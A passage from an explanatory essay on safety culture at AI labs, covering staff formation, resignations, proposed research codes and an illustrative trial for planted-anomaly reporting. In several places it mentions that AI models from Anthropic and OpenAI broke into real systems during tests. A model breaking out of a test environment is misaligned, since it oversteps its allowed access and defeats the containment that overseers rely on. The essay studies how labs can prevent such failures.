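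Anthropic's position is close to the one Coxon attributed to its staff. The company has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. It made a similar argument in February when it dropped its promise to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman has backed the plan, according to Constantin. Nolan notes that executives at both companies deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability. They argue that more powerful models usually follow people's intentions better, although the consequences are worse when they don't.

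Marks's remark about seniority matters for all three explanations of safety culture. Supporters of changing the organisation want to give more authority to people who see the danger, as engineers did before the *Challenger* launch. If Marks is right, the people at Anthropic who worry most already have that authority. A separate chain of command for the safety team would not change much if the people at the top of both chains think the company has to stay ahead of its competitors. They say the behaviour of other companies holds them back, and this supports a rule that binds every lab.

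Their own account may be too kind to them. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and was reportedly hoping for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, so its leaders also have financial reasons to stay in the race. People easily find noble arguments for what already suits them, which is why Hagendorff thought AI developers needed prudence as well as care. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's staff have judged the race correctly or have talked each other into a mistaken view of it, in which case formation has worked but taught them the wrong lesson.

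Coxon's comparison also concerns only one large decision, whether to build more powerful AI. People who can't stop a race may still check network connections, read logs and listen to junior colleagues. The summer's incidents do not suggest a big difference between the two companies even in this daily work, since models from both got into real systems during tests. But a few accidents are not enough to compare the care that thousands of people take each day.

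There are several other reasons not to rest much on the comparison:

- Coxon saw the two companies at different times. OpenAI's staff may have become more worried since he left, particularly after July.
- He worked on training research, and people in other teams may think differently. Hubinger and Marks both lead safety work, so they are also unlikely to be typical.
- They could confirm what he said about Anthropic, but they could not vouch for OpenAI. Robinson, who could, complained about the pace of work and said nothing so harsh about his colleagues.
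- People choose where to work. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Leike followed them later. If worried people move to Anthropic and less worried people stay at OpenAI, the companies will differ even if neither has changed anybody's mind.

The pattern Marks described is ambiguous in the same way. Senior staff might be more concerned because years in the lab have formed them, because they see more alarming results, or because worried people founded the company and still hold the senior jobs. Only the first would be evidence for formation. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask the same people the same questions over several years, as Cech did with engineering students.

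### Thirteen hundred signatures

Hubinger and Marks were less isolated than earlier critics had been. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The 2024 open letter on the right to warn had 13 signatories.

A hundredfold increase in two years looks like a professional norm beginning to form. AI researchers have mostly lacked a shared sense of what their profession expects of them, whoever employs them. People at competing companies signed the July letter, so a researcher at Meta could see that respected people elsewhere shared the same worry. Voicing a concern is easier once enough others have signed their names to it. The letter may also have had some effect, since Nolan suggests that growing concern among staff was part of why OpenAI and Anthropic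 later paused some of their training.

However, an institutional norm needs enforcement as well as agreement, and nothing suggests that researchers who declined to sign lost any standing. The labs employ many thousands of people, so most did not sign. Signing was also fairly easy, because the request was for tools that would slow everybody down, and signatories could keep working at full speed until those tools existed. By contrast, a norm that made a lab safer day to day would require people to act on it themselves, for example by refusing to run a dangerous test until someone else had checked the set-up.

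The letter is still better evidence about lab staff than any single resignation, because so many signers had jobs to lose. Like the older survey of conference authors, it shows that concern is common. It also shows that more than a thousand people were willing to voice that concern to their employers and the public.

### Who leaves and who stays

Public resignations give a distorted picture of a lab. Contented employees rarely write publicly about staying, and most people who leave do so quietly, for a better offer or a rest. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also discouraged former employees from criticising the company, so the lack of complaints from earlier years does not show that all was well. Outsiders can learn little from a long list of resignations without knowing how many people could have resigned and did not.

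Departures can also change the culture they are supposed to reveal. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organisation, which then loses the people who would have complained most effectively. The 2022 interviews contain a small example. Four of the developers knew what was right but could not do it, and three of them left their team or company. The fourth stayed because earlier ethical problems in the same team had ended well.

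An invented example shows how quickly this could matter. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 200 would insist on delaying an unsafe launch. Each year a quarter of these careful staff leave in frustration, compared with a tenth of everyone else. The lab replaces everyone who leaves, and a fifth of the new hires are careful, the same share as at the start.

| | Careful staff out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
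| At the start | 200 |
| After one year | 176 |
| After two years | 157 |
| After three years | 143 |
| In the long run | 91 |

In the first year, 50 careful people leave and only 26 arrive. The number of careful staff eventually falls by more than half, although nobody's character has changed and the lab hires as well as before. To keep 200 careful staff, nearly two in five of its new hires would have to be careful. An ethics course would have to be very effective to make up the difference, and finding out why the careful people are leaving might take less effort.

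Departures can also make a lab more careful, even if it teaches nobody anything, when careless people find it slow and irritating and leave sooner than careful ones. Careful people who leave one lab may strengthen another, as Leike presumably did, but the industry as a whole gains from his move only if he can do better work there.

Leaving a lab sometimes achieves more than staying. Robinson reached more readers with one essay than he is likely to have reached with 12 safety reports. Matias (2026), who knows Robinson, called him one of the wisest and most principled people he had met, and wrote that others should take notice when someone like that decides a problem is too deep to solve from inside.

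A lab needs people like that to stay. Hubinger and Marks said alarming things about their employer but were still leading their teams when Nolan wrote about them. This is modest evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism, at least from senior staff whose views are not far from its own. OpenAI has lost the person who led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which the company announced in August it would rewrite.

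## How formation could be tried and tested in a lab

Nobody has published a trial in an AI lab that tests whether forming staff makes them act more safely. But several people have proposed ways to form staff, and the labs' own documents show that labs already use parts of these methods.

### Manheim's doubts

David Manheim, who researches AI policy, argued in a 2023 preprint, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, that a safety culture would be valuable but that AI companies were unlikely to develop one unaided. AI researchers don't agree about what they are trying to prevent, as people in a safety culture usually do. People also pay more attention to dangers that can hurt them personally, whereas most harm from AI is rare, lies in the future or falls on someone else. Other industries maintain their safety cultures with checklists and drills, which Manheim thought did not suit most AI risks.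 People in AI had also already picked up habits that would be hard to change, from universities where few people consider the risks of their work and from start-ups that admire speed.

The incidents of 2026 weaken some of Manheim's reasons. Staff at several labs now have their own failures to learn from, and a checklist would have been enough to deal with an open network connection. The reasons are stronger for dangers that have not yet happened.

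To replace the missing drills, Manheim suggested that labs search systematically for future risks, invite audits, and practise *red-teaming*, attacking their own systems to find faults. People who do this often enough might come to expect failure, as pilots do. But red-teaming would become a ritual if the attackers learned which findings their managers didn't want to hear. Manheim thought audits do most good where people already care about safety, but that elsewhere they can at least make the lack of care widely known.

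### A code for safety researchers

Navaie found that safety researchers discuss their limitations but cite no outside checks, and proposes a code of eight principles as a remedy. Researchers would publish their plans and materials, report failures as well as successes, and claim no more than their evidence supports. They would have an independent team try to break any major result, keep data and code usable for others, and publish the results of red-teaming. They would also keep a running list of what they don't know and state which decisions a result can and cannot support.

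The requirements for a claim would increase with its stakes. Someone with an early idea would mainly have to label it as conjecture and list the uncertainties. A claim that a method makes models less likely to deceive people would need an independent replication or a hostile test, and a claim used to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles. Labs could withhold dangerous material or trade secrets, but named people would have to sign a public log of what kind of material was withheld and when the decision would be reconsidered.

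The code is meant to work by making doubt an ordinary part of the job. Navaie expects some people to follow it only superficially and proposes seven countermeasures. One is to choose by lottery which important claims a third party must verify, which is meant to stop labs from avoiding verification by understating the importance of their strongest claims. With its auditors, committees and lotteries, the code looks more like a compliance regime than a set of norms, but rules can also form people, as the Michigan hospitals' checklist did.

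Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of the code's principles, and all eight got zero for full reporting and for keeping a structured account of uncertainty. The papers are older than the code, so their scores show how much it would require, not whether it would help. If only one lab adopted the code, that lab would take on burdens that its rivals avoided, so Navaie wants conferences, funders or regulators to require it.

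Anthropic already does something similar for its most important claims. Since April, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who elect part of Anthropic's board, to request an external review of the company's risk reports. The trust also approves the reviewers.

### Saunders's principles

William Saunders worked on AI alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning. In 2024 he published eight principles for people in the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a human can:

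1. Seek the broadest legitimate authority for a dangerous decision, and at least involve someone with no money or power at stake.
2. Don't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. Write down in advance when you would stop racing.
4. Keep checking how close your rivals really are.
5. Weigh how bad it would be for them to win against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously try the alternatives, such as negotiation.
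7. Don't give power to people whom nobody can hold accountable.
8. Notice when you can no longer keep to your principles. The safest default is then to leave.

Saunders wanted principles that would still guide people when they were biased, misinformed or influenced by colleagues. Someone who has written down when they would stop can later compare any excuse for continuing with what they wrote. But nobody else checks a private list, and its owner can always decide that the conditions for stopping have not quite been met.

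Saunders began thinking about these principles when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework. The first draft did not say whether the company would release a system it knew to be at the "Critical" level of risk, and a senior executive asked him, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to, and the company made that promise. The rule that came from their judgement stayed in place after many or all of those who spoke up, by his account, had left.

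Anthropic's old promise to pause was something like the exit strategy in Saunders's third principle. The promise dated from the company's first safety policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped it in February and clarified in April that it "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it thinks fit, which is much weaker than deciding beforehand when to pause.

### Practices borrowed from dangerous industries

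*High-reliability organisations*, such as some nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, run hazardous technology with very few accidents. According to *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), they study near misses as well as failures. They also spread the description of an anomaly throughout the organisation instead of sending it up a fixed path, hoping it will reach someone who understands it. The memos about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse never reached such a person. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI do the same, with an easy way to report near misses and a routine for turning each report into a better test or policy.

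Researchers mostly identified these habits by watching organisations that were already safe, which doesn't prove that a lab would become safer by copying them. A lab might start with the following:

| Practice | How it should change conduct | How it could become a ritual |
|---|---|---|
| Regular case conferences on near misses, like those surgeons hold | Staff hear respected colleagues admit mistakes, and learn what to look for | Teams present only harmless cases that they have already solved |
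| Supervised apprenticeship | A new engineer sets up tests under a careful colleague's eye until the checks are a habit | The colleague signs the form without watching, or teaches the shortcuts |
| Hiring from high-hazard industries | Newcomers bring habits that another industry has formed, and question what insiders take for granted | The lab mentions them in its publicity and ignores their advice |

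The nearest thing to a published case conference is Anthropic's July account of its models' break-ins. The company listed the precautions that it and its contractor had missed, and said it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture". But this was a public report on real break-ins, which Anthropic looked for only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. A regular case conference would deal with smaller problems, before anybody got hurt.

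Anthropic has also disclosed smaller lapses. In 2024, after a year under its first safety policy, it reported that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days late. It then extended the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That change may well have been sensible, but a case conference that always responded to a missed standard by relaxing it would teach people to normalise deviance.

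In the spring of 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers into security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back. This resembles young doctors' rotations through hospital departments, although Anthropic did it to get urgent work done, not to form people. It would be easy to find out whether those researchers are now more careful than colleagues who stayed in model training, as long as someone checked how the company chose who moved.

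Labs have done less about hiring. Anthropic and OpenAI have recruited specialists in chemicals and explosives, according to Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists*, but their job is to judge how people might misuse models. David Robinson complained that he had met nobody at OpenAI who knew how a dangerous industry runs itself. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that Boeing's culture led to irresponsible decisions even in an industry famous for safety. A lab hiring from such industries should therefore look into the particular employer a candidate comes from.

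Both companies have also written down how staff should speak up. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff to raise safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not resolved, and tells managers to listen and pass them on. The compliance team can take a concern to senior leaders, the internal safety advisers or a committee of the board. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for AI safety concerns. Anthropic lets employees make informal inquiries about possible breaches of its safety policy, which should suit people who have noticed something odd but aren't yet sure it matters.

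A reporting channel is useful only if people use it, and a lab could directly measure whether staff do and whether managers respond. The EU's Code of Practice, as summarised by ASIS International, includes channels that staff use and managers respond to among its examples of a healthy risk culture.

### An illustrative trial

Suppose several labs agreed to test whether formation makes staff more likely to report that something is wrong. The design below and its numbers are illustrative. The labs would randomise whole teams, because teammates copy each other and could hardly work under different rules.

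| | No new rule | Stricter sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| **No programme** | Teams carry on as before | A second person must verify each test set-up before the test can run |
| **Formation programme** | Six months of case conferences and supervised practice | Both |

The researchers would then plant anomalies, such as a mock network that responds when it should be sealed or a log with an hour missing, and record whether staff reported them. Airports test security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The anomalies must be harmless, and someone outside the team must know about each one. Staff should hear beforehand that such tests happen and that nobody will be punished for missing an anomaly.

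Everyone would meet two anomalies, one that the sign-off covers and one that it doesn't. If the case for formation is right, the programme should help most with the second. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, or a team could get a perfect score by reporting everything.

Suppose that 40% of staff in the untreated teams report a given anomaly, and the labs want to be able to detect a rise to 55%. The number of people needed in each arm of the trial is roughly

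n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170

- The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level. If the programme had no effect, the trial would wrongly find one 5% of the time.
- The 0.84 comes from 80% power. If the programme really raised reporting to 55%, the trial would detect this four times in five.
- The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance, for a group that reports 40% of the time and one that reports 55%.
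- The last bracket is the difference the labs hope to find. Because it is squared, a rise of 5 points instead of 15 would take about nine times as many people.

This formula treats people as independent, but teammates share a manager and a set of habits, so another person from the same team adds less information than one from a new team. The *intra-team correlation* is the share of the variation in reporting that lies between teams rather than within them. If it is 0.05 and each team has 15 members, the trial needs 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7 times as many people, or 289 per arm (about 20 teams). The 0.05 is a guess, and a correlation of 0.10 would require 28 teams per arm, so the labs should first estimate it in a small pilot.

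Four arms of 20 teams would require 80 teams, or 1,200 people, all doing work in which anomalies turn up. A single lab is unlikely to have that many. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, so the trial would have to include many engineers who train models or build products. Teams in the same building also talk to each other, so untreated teams might pick up the new habits. Running the trial at several labs could spread the teams out. Each lab should randomise its own teams across all four arms, so that differences between companies don't distort the comparison.

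A single lab might manage two arms, the sign-off alone and the sign-off with formation, which would test the modest claim that formation helps in addition to rules. Testing the bolder claim, that formation can replace rules, would require the other arms as well. To test whether formation works better with the sign-off than without it, the labs would need about twice as many people per arm to detect a 15-point difference between the two effects. They could also test whether the order matters by giving the formation-only teams the sign-off after six months and the sign-off-only teams the programme, so that after a year both groups would have had both.

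A rise of 15 points may be too optimistic. In 2025 Grant Ho and colleagues reported a trial that sent ten fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. Training reduced the share who fell for them by less than two percentage points. But much of that training was a web page that people closed almost at once, so six months of supervised practice should do better.

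### What the trial would miss

Reporting a planted fault takes attention but not much courage. The researchers could make it harder by having a manager say the results are due on Friday, though this would reduce everyone's trust in managers. Six months is also short compared with the years it takes to form a doctor. And as with safety climate surveys, nobody has shown that a lab whose staff report more planted faults is less likely to have a disaster. Kroll and colleagues might object to the experiment itself, since they warn against treating a safety culture as a component an organisation can add.

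The trial's largest gap is that it would cover only the lower levels of staff. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) observes that senior managers make the major decisions about risk, while people several levels below them create and notice much of it. When Saunders was at OpenAI, the chief executive was the main judge of whether a system was safe enough to release. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. Counting planted faults would not show whether that was a good decision.

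Each lab has one chief executive, who makes only a few such decisions, so researchers can't randomise them and can hardly stage a fake one. They could put executives through a rehearsal, but people are poor judges of what they would do under pressure, as the Amsterdam students showed. A test based on Saunders's third principle would reveal more. Leaders could write down the conditions under which they would stop a release or a training run and leave a dated copy with an outside body. After several years, someone could count, across several labs, how often those conditions had arisen and how often the leaders had stopped.
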